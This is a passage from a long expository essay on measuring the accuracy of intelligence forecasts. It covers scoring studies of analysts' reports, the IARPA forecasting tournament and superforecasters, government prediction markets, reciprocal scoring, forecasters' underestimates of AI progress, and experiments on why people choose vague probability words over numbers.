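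Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and the key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. These yielded 237 events, of which the researchers could score 187. For the other 50, the raters disagreed or could not tell what had happened. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time, the rate one would expect if each was right about 88 percent of the time. The readers' probability estimates correlated fairly well, at about 0.7, but one reader's averaged 71 percent and another's 62.

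The average error was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for answering "50 percent" every time. The result looks poor because the authors mostly wrote about events they thought likely but not certain, and 61 percent of the inferred probabilities fell between about 70 and 90 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of 75 percent would have an average error of 0.375.

Calibration was better than the error suggests. Of the 51 events that readers rated about 90 percent likely, 41 happened, as did 29 of the 34 they rated about 80 percent likely. Across all levels, the average gap between the inferred probability and the actual frequency was 11 percentage points. Readers made most of their estimates years after the events, so hindsight could have helped them. But they rated three Stratfor documents from 2011 near the start of the forecast period, and the gap for those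 was 13 points, compared with 12 for the older documents.

It is still unclear how much credit the authors deserve. The readers knew the subject and may have used their own good judgment to interpret vague phrases.

### A disputed contest with a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the method to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the American agencies. Participants traded shares in possible events, using points instead of money, and the price served as a probability. The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 reports by teams of leading analysts. One to four experienced readers inferred probabilities for each question.

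The researchers kept the reports' loose wording for 28 questions and defined the other 71 precisely. In their invented example of a precise question, analysts "cannot rule out" that one group might confront another's militia, which could lead to widespread fighting. The matching question is whether clashes between the groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, with at least ten dead on each side, before a set date. Readers had to infer the probability of an event that the passage never mentions. The organization that produced each report reviewed the questions, which probably made them more sensible, but the analysts had still not forecast those events.

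On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their figures differed by 50 percentage points or more. When two readings are exactly 50 points apart, their variance adds 0.0625 to their average Brier score, whatever the outcome.

The market's average absolute error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416. The reports were between 13 and 237 days old when the questions reached the market, but newer information does not seem to explain the market's lead, which was largest over the newest reports and almost disappeared for those more than 50 days old.

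Neither source was well calibrated. Of the 24 events that readers put at around 70 percent, only eight happened. The calibration figures imply that 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering "no" to every question would have given an average error of about 0.18 and beaten the market. This is partly because absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule and favours flat yes-or-no answers. Stastny and Lehner suspect that the questions were unusually hard. The analysts may also have mentioned some dangers because they would be serious, and readers may have mistaken this for a sign that those dangers were likely.

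David Mandel, who studies intelligence analysis at Canada's defence research agency, thought the contest had mainly tested the readers. Each reader had made a personal forecast before opening the report. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) calculated that these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188. When the same people tried to infer the report's forecast, their score worsened to 0.252. Because individuals working alone had matched the market, the wisdom of crowds could not easily explain the market's lead over the reports.

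Mandel also found that the probabilities readers inferred from the reports tended to follow their personal ones, with a correlation of 0.52. The best of the five readers had an average score of 0.145 and the worst 0.362. Mandel found that the better forecasters also extracted better forecasts, so the reports' measured accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that some correlation is inevitable when two forecasts are about the same events. If you guess Toronto's temperature for each month and then copy a website's forecast, the two lists will correlate because summer is warmer than winter. They therefore compared each reader's personal forecasts with the *other* readers' inferred probabilities. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. From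 this they estimated, very roughly, that readers' personal views accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

They also denied that a phrase like "fair chance" has a correct numerical equivalent, since its author may have meant nothing more exact. They had aimed to score the reports as readers understood them.

The Toronto argument is sound, though the 12 percent is based on small groups of shared questions. For one pair of readers, who had 22 questions in common, the correlation was −0.40. Scoring reports as readers understand them is reasonable, since officials act on what they understand. But this scoring can't show that the market's participants had better judgment than the people who wrote the reports. The reply also doesn't explain why the readers' personal forecasts did as well as the market.

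Even so, experienced readers got less accurate forecasts from these reports than the market offered, and they often drew very different forecasts from the same report. The reports' writers may have judged badly or written unclearly, and the scores can't separate the two. Mandel proposed a test that could, in which analysts would answer the market's questions in their usual way, some using the seven official terms and others using numbers.

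Readers learned something from the reports. In 37 cases, they moved their personal forecasts in the opposite direction to the one the report implied, and 32 of these changes made their forecasts more accurate. One reader started at 60 percent, took the report to imply 75, and dropped to 25. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that a report's account of causes can be useful even when its forecast is not.

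### Numbers recorded in advance

Analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials in Ottawa, recorded the probabilities they meant, so later readers didn't have to infer them. They usually wrote a number beside an unconditional forecast in the internal version of the report, choosing from nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10. One analyst judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months and wrote 1/10, but the finished report contained only the words.

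Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, written by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. Outside experts determined the outcomes. In 94 percent of cases the analysts had been on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. That score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = variance of outcomes − informativeness + calibration error

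0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Someone who always forecast the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' ability to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't reduced this by about three quarters. Their calibration error corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between forecasts and observed frequencies.

Most of that gap came from underconfidence. When the analysts judged an event likely, it happened more often than they had forecast, and when they judged it unlikely, it happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that using more extreme numbers, such as 90 percent instead of 75, would have cut the gap to about 5 points. They chose this adjustment after seeing the outcomes, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

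The calibration error of 0.016 is close to the 0.018 that Lehner and colleagues found with inferred probabilities, but the Canadian figure is much better evidence of the analysts' skill. The Canadian analysts committed to their numbers before the events, so no reader's knowledge could have improved them. The finding of underconfidence also depends on having the analysts' own numbers. The studies of probability scales found that readers often take a strong phrase such as "very likely" to mean a lower probability than its official definition. If readers had supplied the Canadian numbers, their caution could have made perfectly calibrated analysts look underconfident.

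In a later study of the Canadian forecasts, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that accuracy was high whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves, but fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words.

Good scores may also reflect easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, compared forecasting on easy questions to predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it changes little, rather than in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had scores of 0 or 0.01, and 96 percent covered periods of less than a year. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could make a surprise look obvious.

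A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found two signs that easy questions were not the main reason for the Canadian analysts' good results. The key judgments, which were presented as the most authoritative in each report, were as accurate as the rest. The forecasts closest to 0 or 100 percent, presumably the easiest, separated events from non-events less well than the less certain forecasts did. These findings don't show that the analysts were better than Tetlock's experts, who answered different questions and often looked five years or more ahead.

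### The case for scoring estimates

Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, says that many American officials prefer critical reviews of reports to measurement, and warns that such reviews often teach the wrong lessons. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) addressed the agencies' objections one by one in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

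Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the aim of scoring forecasts is to measure the analysts, who answer many questions, and not the true odds of each event. They are replying to the objection that every intelligence question is unique, so nobody can check a forecast of 60 percent by repeating the situation. If the same question kept coming up, an agency could count past results and would hardly need an analyst's judgment.

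Some officials compare intelligence to baseball, where even the best hitters usually fail, and conclude that no fair score exists. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that a batting average is a bad model, because it gives "almost certain" and "likely" the same credit when the event happens. The Brier score avoids this problem but depends on how difficult the question is. The best possible forecast scores 0.25 on a coin toss but averages about 0.07 on whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore recommend comparing only analysts who work on similar problems, just as nobody ranks heart surgeons against orthopedists by how many patients survive.

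Agencies also object that scoring would force them to publish numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser offer three ways to avoid this. An agency could assign each official term a standard value, such as 65 percent for "likely". Analysts could privately record what they meant, much as the Canadians did. Or the agency could use no numbers and check whether events called "likely" happen more often than those called "unlikely". The private record seems best, because the standard value hides differences between analysts and the comparison can't measure the size of an error.

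They also address cost, responding to Abbot Smith, who had despaired of reviewing at least 25,000 judgments from nearly twenty years of estimates. They calculate that four people could keep up by checking one judgment a day each. That is slightly optimistic, since Smith's total comes to about 1,300 a year and four people working a normal calendar would check about 1,000. But even six people would be a trivial expense for an intelligence service.

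Friedman and Zeckhauser expect many analysts to benefit from scoring. At present, a good analyst who is unlucky on one famous case has no wider record to point to, and neither do whole agencies. When the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised Washington, members of Congress called this another intelligence failure, and the agencies could not show how often they had been right about the region. Scores could also settle old arguments about method, such as whether the long review of draft estimates makes them more accurate.

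An average score can still mislead. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad, and that nobody would praise an analyst whose only mistake was to miss World War III. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest rating each estimate's priority before the outcome is known and giving the important ones more weight. This would help, but the events that matter most are rare, so an agency may never have enough cases to tell skill from luck.

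### Missing numbers and missing events

Researchers can score a forecast that gives no number by having readers estimate one, but only if the forecast specifies an event they can check. Stratfor's 2006 forecast for Iran, for example, gave Ayatollah Mesbah Yazdi "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts at the next election. Readers will disagree about "fair chance", but anyone can look up who won a seat. Using readers' estimates adds some error to the score. Researchers can measure the part that comes from disagreement among readers, but the readers' average may also differ from what the author meant, and nobody can measure that gap unless the author kept a private number.

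Stratfor also wrote that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". Replacing "likely" with "70 percent" would not make this forecast scorable, because each side could claim after a negotiated settlement that the other had backed down, and "eventually" has no deadline. A researcher could substitute a defined event, such as a halt to uranium enrichment by a certain date, but would then be scoring a different forecast.

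Even in the Canadian unit, where analysts were used to giving numbers, many forecasts lacked a number or a clear outcome. Of its 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Treating all of these as 50 percent worsened the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, which was still good. Of the 1,943 forecasts with numbers, 381 had unclear outcomes, usually because the analysts had not defined the event well enough. When Mandel and Barnes counted these as partly true, the average was 0.090. Their main result therefore held up, but this test doesn't show whether any of the 381 forecasts was right. In the 2017 follow-up, the researchers could not code 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts, or 44 percent, and blamed imprecise language.

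Leaving unscorable forecasts out of the average creates the same loophole that helped the vaguest pundits in the Hamilton study. An agency that scores its forecasts should therefore report how many it could not score, alongside the average for the rest.

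## Forecasting tournaments and numeric commitments, 2011–2026

When researchers score published reports, they have to discard many forecasts because nobody can say what outcome would have counted as correct. Organizers of forecasting tournaments avoid this by writing the questions before anyone makes a forecast. All entrants answer the same questions with numbers.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began the best-known forecasting tournament in 2011. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes the aim as finding better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine" the judgments of many analysts. Five university groups competed, and IARPA wanted forecasts at least 50 percent better than the state of the art. The winning group was the Good Judgment Project, which was led by Philip Tetlock and the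 psychologist Barbara Mellers and had achieved an improvement of more than 70 percent by the end. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA dropped the other groups after two years, and the project continued until 2015.

### From question to ranking

IARPA chose the questions and sent every group the same list. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives examples such as whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter, or whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. IARPA picked topics that mattered to foreign policy, whether or not they suited statistical models, but it insisted on wording precise enough for judges to record an outcome later.

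Volunteers entered their probabilities on a website and could revise them until the question closed. Their scores were averaged over every day the question was open, so being right early helped, and correcting a bad forecast the night before the deadline made little difference. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. Someone who says 40 percent for the first 60 days and 90 percent for the last 40 gets a Brier score of 0.36 on each early day and 0.01 on each later one, for an average of 0.22. Someone who says 90 percent throughout gets a better average, 0.01.

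Once the judges had recorded the outcomes, the organizers averaged the scores over days and questions and ranked the groups. The Good Judgment Project also ranked its own volunteers and named the top 2 percent "superforecasters" each year.

Under these rules, forecasters lose most of the excuses that experts gave Tetlock in *Expert Political Judgment*. They don't write the questions, so they can't leave the event or the deadline vague. The organizers keep a dated record of each forecast, so a forecaster who remembers 30 percent as 60 percent can be corrected. Forecasters also can't blame a bad score on hard questions, since their rivals answered the same ones. Abbot Smith had no rival forecasts for comparison when he tried to grade the CIA's estimates.

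A forecaster with no idea about a yes-or-no question can still enter 50 percent and receive a score of 0.25. If the question is that hard, most rivals will do no better. But the average score over the whole tournament was 0.153, so a volunteer who entered 50 percent on every question would have done much worse than average.

Forecasters can still exploit the scoring in two ways. First, they may skip the hard questions. RAND, a research organization that later ran a similar contest, ranked people by *relative* Brier score, which compares each forecaster with others on the same questions, so picking easy ones brings little advantage. Second, ranking weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose everyone is tied before the last question, you think the event is 60 percent likely, and all your rivals have said 60 percent. If you also say 60, you tie, but if you say 80, you have a 60 percent chance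 of winning outright, even though your expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. Such gambles matter less over hundreds of questions than in a short contest.

### Training, teams and top forecasters

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found support for three ways to improve accuracy: training forecasters, putting them in teams, and grouping the best ones together ("tracking").

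The project chose volunteers at random for about an hour of training in how to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), extrapolate trends and watch for common biases. It also randomly assigned some volunteers to online teams and left others to work alone. Untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, while trained people in teams averaged 0.136, or 28 percent lower. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the advantage of teams at about 10 percent.

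Because the assignment was random, ability is unlikely to explain much of these differences. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events over two years, reports that volunteers with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds made better forecasts.

Superforecasters averaged 0.093, about half the score of untrained people working alone. If they had reached the top 2 percent by luck, most of them should have slipped back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. That is good evidence of skill, but the project had also put them in elite teams, so we can't tell from it how much of the skill was individual. The Association for Psychological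 Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams were more likely than others to share news and question each other.

The project then pooled its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. It also pushed the pooled figure towards 0 or 100 percent, which forecasters call extremizing. It did this because if several people hold different pieces of evidence and each says 70 percent, their combined evidence is stronger than what any one of them has, and the best joint forecast is above 70. A simple way to extremize is to square the odds, so that 70 to 30 becomes 4,900 to 900, or about 84 percent. When everyone has seen the same evidence, the adjustment makes the forecast too extreme. President Obama's advisers had mostly seen the same intelligence on the bin Laden compound, so there would have been little reason to push their average far above 61 percent.

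### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The tournament also produced data on officials' long-standing claim that the evidence in foreign affairs can't support precise probabilities. A leading intelligence textbook asks what, apart from greater conviction, separates a 7-in-10 chance from a 6-in-10 chance. If the claim is right, the volunteers' exact numbers were mostly noise, and rounding them should not make the forecasts less accurate.

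Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from the 1,832 people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range it fell in, as if the forecaster had used a word and the reader had converted it back into a number. They did this for several vocabularies, including the official American scale of seven terms and a set of three equal ranges for low, moderate and high confidence. The crudest had two ranges, to stand for estimative verbs like "we judge", which suggest only that a claim is more likely true than false.

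A forecast of 4 percent for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0016. On the official scale, the forecast becomes about 3 percent, which slightly lowers the error. With three levels it becomes 17 percent and the error rises to 0.028, and with two categories it becomes 25 percent and the error rises to 0.0625.

The table shows how much worse the average question's score became after rounding:

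| | Average Brier score before rounding | Official seven terms | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

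Friedman and colleagues conclude that vague wording consistently sacrifices accuracy, and most of all for the best forecasters. Both points are true, but the results for the official scale weaken the case for numbers. Using that scale worsened a score of 0.153 by only 0.7 percent, or about 0.001, while working in a team improved scores by more than ten times that amount. For most forecasters, then, a word scale loses very little accuracy if writers and readers apply it strictly.

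The large losses in accuracy come from vocabularies with only two or three categories. Intelligence agencies have often used such vocabularies, as in the 2002 Iraq estimate ("we judge") and the 2007 Iran estimate ("high confidence"). An agency that made its analysts replace these phrases with the seven official terms would get most of the benefit of using numbers.

Where the boundaries fall also matters. Seven equal ranges, each about 14 percentage points wide, worsened superforecasters' scores by 40 percent, compared with 6 percent for the official scale. The official scale has narrow ranges at the ends, so it separates a 3 percent chance from a 13 percent chance, while the equal ranges group them together. This is a good argument against merging "almost certain" with "very likely", even though readers confuse them.

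The 562 percent figure can mislead because Friedman and colleagues measured the change in score on each question as a proportion and then averaged the proportions. When superforecasters are nearly sure and right, their score is close to zero, so even a small addition multiplies it. The score on the median question got 142 percent worse. A score of 0.01 that gets 562 percent worse is still only 0.066, far better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

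The test's biggest weakness is its assumption that a reader who sees "likely" knows it means 55 to 80 percent and settles on the midpoint. In Bonnie Wintle's experiment, only 32 percent of interpretations matched the official ranges when readers had no guide. Suppose readers' figures for a term typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points. That spread adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to their average Brier score, about twenty times the loss from rounding. So most of the accuracy lost by using words probably comes from misreading, which this study leaves out.

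All the forecasters gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign people to use words or numbers, so analysts who think in words from the start might reach different judgments. Their judgments could be worse because they distinguish less finely between probabilities, or better, since officials in one experiment became more overconfident when they made estimates in numbers.

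People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results are weak evidence about estimates that look several years ahead. Easy questions don't explain the losses, because the researchers found broadly similar results after excluding the "lay-ups", near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks before a question closed.

They also asked how many categories a forecaster can use before finer distinctions stop making a detectable difference. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters. For all forecasters together, the average across questions was 6.1, which again suggests that seven terms are roughly enough for ordinary purposes. Practice and training predicted who could use more categories, while education and skill with numbers predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for accuracy, so Sherman Kent's "poets" could apparently learn to give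 useful probabilities too.

### The market inside the agencies

While the volunteers competed in public, the agencies were running a prediction market on a classified network, which IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had opened in 2010. Stastny and Lehner found this market more accurate than analysts' reports, but Mandel disputed the result. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

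The Good Judgment Project's volunteers outperformed this market without access to classified information. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) put the margin at 25 to 30 percent in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, but their source is an interview with Tetlock, whose team won. They recommend asking people for probabilities directly instead of running a market, partly because traders can profit from good timing as well as from good forecasts.

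The agencies made almost no use of the market or the volunteers' forecasts. The National Intelligence Council ran the market for a while, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not research. Funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its existence. Nobody whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts like the volunteers' in a finished report.

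They interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic incentives, including analysts' fear of being scored and the lack of any office responsible for the tools. Fifty-six percent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48 percent thought people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent blamed the difficulty of using the platforms. One interviewee, explaining why he had not used such platforms in his work as an analyst, said he had taken the participants for "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job". ("IC" is the intelligence community.)

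Several interviewees said that a forecasting programme needs a senior champion who asks for the numbers. The interviewees mostly had some connection to forecasting projects, and they were giving opinions about causes. But their account fits what happened in the 1970s, when the Defense Intelligence Agency stopped using percentages after the people who had sponsored the practice left.

Some decisions depend on whether a chance is 20 percent or 40 percent, though one interviewee argued that most major ones don't. If a rescue mission is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 30 percent, an official should approve it at 40 and refuse it at 20. A CIA officer who reviewed Friedman's *War and Chance* under the pen name Charles Heard made a better version of the interviewee's objection, writing that policy comes out of rivalries, existing commitments and domestic politics, so careful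 probabilities can help officials without settling what they do. This explains why demand was weak, but it gives no reason to prefer vague estimates.

### Cosmic Bazaar and the American successors

Britain started later and opened its contest to more of the government. In April 2020 its government launched Cosmic Bazaar, where civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a given date (The Economist, *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, 2021). A year later, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, with a place in the rankings as the only reward. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American programme that had agreed to put identical questions to its own forecasters and Britain's. These figures show that officials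 will take part, but not how accurate their forecasts are or whether ministers pay attention to them.

INFER grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University. The National Intelligence Council backed it, and the University of Maryland opened INFER's public platform in February 2022, with plans for two more platforms inside the government. RAND took INFER over and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make it "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise" (RAND, 2025). The programme has since ended, leaving only a read-only archive.

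In 2022 Ciocca and colleagues asked policy experts and former analysts how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74 percent. This forecast would be hard to score because the earliest deadline is 2027 and nobody defined "adopt". People could disagree, for example, about whether INFER already counted, given that nobody kept it.

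Some researchers now have more modest aims. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods, not a replacement for them. Analysts who think a crowd is competing with them may accept this more readily, but forecasting still lacks an office and a budget.

### Questions that nobody can score yet

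RAND's archive holds 409 questions, 298 of them scored. Some of the other 111 presumably had not resolved when the platform closed. A tournament needs outcomes soon enough to rank people while they are still taking part, which limits the questions its organizers can ask.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, IARPA needed many questions quickly, so it favoured ones that were easy to write and settle, even if they were less relevant to policy. For example, a minister may want to know whether sanctions are changing North Korea's plans, but the organisers might ask forecasters whether North Korea will test a bomb before June. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

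Organizers can reduce the problem by breaking a large question into several small ones. For the sanctions, they might ask about fuel prices in Pyongyang, trade across the Chinese border and the number of missile tests, all by the end of the year. They can score each answer, but somebody still has to judge what the answers together imply about the large question, and that judgment can't be scored against an outcome.

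Other questions resolve too late, such as whether a nuclear war will happen before 2100, or never, such as whether the Bay of Pigs landing would have succeeded with American air support. Smith's puzzle about events that a warning helped prevent poses the same problem.

Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organizers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If the second group's median for nuclear war is 4 percent, someone in the first group who predicted 6 percent is penalized for being two points off, and the organizers can calculate that penalty this year instead of in 2100.

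The method relies on each group expecting the other to try hard to be right. Each forecaster's best guess at what the other group will conclude from the evidence is then close to their own conclusion. Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that resolved, and people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes.

Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and agreement is useful only when the other group is roughly right. Someone who knows a fact that the other group lacks, or who has spotted a mistake that nearly everyone else is making, will lose points for using that knowledge.

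### Superforecasters on AI

Forecasts about AI show that skilled forecasters can share such a mistake. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

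Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI systems would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

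A central guess like 32 percent doesn't show how surprised the forecaster should be by a score of 94 percent. Showing that would take a range, or a probability that the score will pass some threshold. But Todd's guess was definite enough for him to report that he had missed.

The superforecasters still have a good record on world politics, but these misses show that success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Many of the misses probably come from one belief, that AI would advance more slowly than it did, so they are closer to one large error than to many independent ones. The tournament's questions mostly concerned politics and economics over a few months, when the safest assumption is often that little will change. Forecasters who had learned to assume this may have done the same with AI, which was changing quickly.

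Reciprocal scoring would have hidden this error. In early 2025, a forecaster who expected much faster progress than the superforecasters did would have lost points for missing their median. Only later results could have shown that the forecaster was right.

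## Whether vagueness is deliberate and whether it protects, 2002–2026

The Good Judgment Project required its volunteers to give numbers. Officials and pundits can usually choose, and they mostly prefer words. Sherman Kent suspected that analysts pick loose phrases to escape responsibility. That strategy makes sense only if people can claim more in loose words than they would dare to in numbers, and if critics judge them less harshly afterwards. The evidence is fairly strong for the first condition but much weaker for the second.

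### Paying people to persuade

The most direct test was *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), which paired 500 "senders" with 500 "receivers". A box held red and blue balls, and each sender saw on a slider roughly what share were red. The receiver couldn't see the slider and had to guess the chance of drawing a red ball. The sender prepared two messages, one giving a percentage and one using a term from a list of 13, such as "improbable" or "almost certain", and then chose which to send.

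Receivers always earned more for an accurate guess. When senders also earned more for an accurate guess, they chose the word 14 percent of the time. That rose to 35 percent when senders earned more for a high guess and 40 percent when they earned more for a low one. In a second study, academic researchers told government policymakers how large an effect a paper had found. Giving the researchers a reason to exaggerate raised their use of words by 29 percentage points, from 13 percent.

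Most people seem to dislike stating a false number. Even when senders had a reason to push the guess up, only 26 percent of the percentages they gave overstated the chance by more than three points. Their verbal messages did so 49 percent of the time, going by the senders' own later account of what each word meant. Somebody who knows the chance is 57 percent may be unwilling to write "66 percent" but happy to write "probable", which is arguably true.

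Words have other attractions, such as sounding more natural, so Thaler and colleagues gave another group a choice between a single percentage and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". Senders chose the range 22 percent of the time when they wanted an accurate guess and just over half the time when they didn't. This suggests that much of the appeal of vagueness is that it lets people exaggerate. People tend to exaggerate about as much as they can justify, and vaguer information lets them justify more, even when they stand to gain the same amount.

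The stretching moved receivers' guesses 15 points in the direction the senders wanted, and telling receivers about the senders' incentives removed only about a fifth of the effect. Senders who were good with numbers were more likely to switch to words, so discomfort with percentages probably wasn't the reason for the switch.

*Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (Piercey, 2009) reports an experiment set in accounting, where people often have a conclusion they would like to reach. Participants' verbal assessments were more biased than their numerical ones, yet seemed easier to justify. Piercey's explanation is that someone who calls a welcome outcome "somewhat possible" can later redefine the phrase if things go badly. Because the new meaning stays loosely connected to the old one, the change doesn't feel like a retraction. An accountant could do this to reassure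 himself, without deceiving anyone else.

People do exploit vague words when they have something to gain, but that doesn't mean a reader can spot them by their wording. In the experiment with the balls, senders with a reason to mislead were about 2.7 times as likely to use words instead of numbers as senders without one. If half of all speakers had such a reason, the chance that a speaker who used a word had a hidden motive would be 73 percent. If only one speaker in ten had one, the chance would be 23 percent.

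Nobody knows the real share. The experiments also rewarded participants for persuading others, so they model a pundit or an official promoting a plan better than an analyst who wants to avoid a reprimand.

### Other reasons for using words

Some analysts express likelihood in words rather than numbers because their employer tells them to. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had printed percentages beside its judgments in 1976, told analysts in a January 2015 memorandum that it "does not condone" percentages for likelihood in its products. That same month, the director of national intelligence gave each official term a numerical range. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reproduce the memorandum in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

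The memorandum also put "may", "might", "could" and "possible" in a column headed "undetermined", together with "do not know" and "unable to assess". An analyst who followed it and wrote "a coup may occur" meant that they had no estimate, but a reader without the memorandum could not have known this. Kent had wanted "possible" to be used in much the same way.

Other analysts object to numbers on principle. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, summarises Alan Barnes's observations of Canadian analysts, who thought it hard to calculate a figure when so much about an event was unknown and worried that a figure would mislead readers. Neither worry is evasive, but the first looks exaggerated, because analysts in the Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied did put numbers on their forecasts, and the forecasts proved accurate.

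Analysts may also prefer words because they fear being graded. Several of the American officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed mentioned this fear. In experiments by Friedman and colleagues, however, people who made their estimates in numbers were *more* overconfident than those who used words. If fear of grading drove the preference for words, one might expect analysts who have to use numbers to drift towards 50 percent instead.

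That is the opposite of what fear of blame predicts. But it is only weak evidence about analysts at work, because the participants were answering a survey that appeared anonymous and no congressional committee was going to read their answers.

The same research suggests that leaving the odds in words helps those who favor risky plans, since numbers made people warier of such plans. The size of this effect among officials is uncertain. In one group of 199, average support for a hostage rescue was 5.33 out of 7 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. In another group of 208, who read about several kinds of mission, the overall effect was close to zero.

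Part of the effect may come from ambiguity itself. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found in *Words or Numbers?* that not knowing exactly what a phrase means interferes with people's decisions, beyond any mistake they make in converting it to a number. Whatever the cause, an official who wants a risky plan approved has some reason to write "likely" that an analyst with no stake in the plan doesn't have.

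This fits an impression Friedman formed while researching *War and Chance*. After speaking to hundreds of practitioners, he thought cynical vagueness was uncommon and occurred mostly at the highest levels of government and punditry. He also distinguishes fear of deserved criticism from fear of undeserved criticism. Being vague to escape deserved criticism is cynical, but an analyst who is vague to escape undeserved criticism may also have her readers' interests in mind, because an agency that loses their trust becomes less useful to them, whether or not it was at fault.

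An impression from interviews may understate how often vagueness is deliberate, because evasive people have little reason to admit it. Still, innocent explanations can account for a great deal of vague writing. Committees can produce it unintentionally, as Kent's Board did with "serious possibility".

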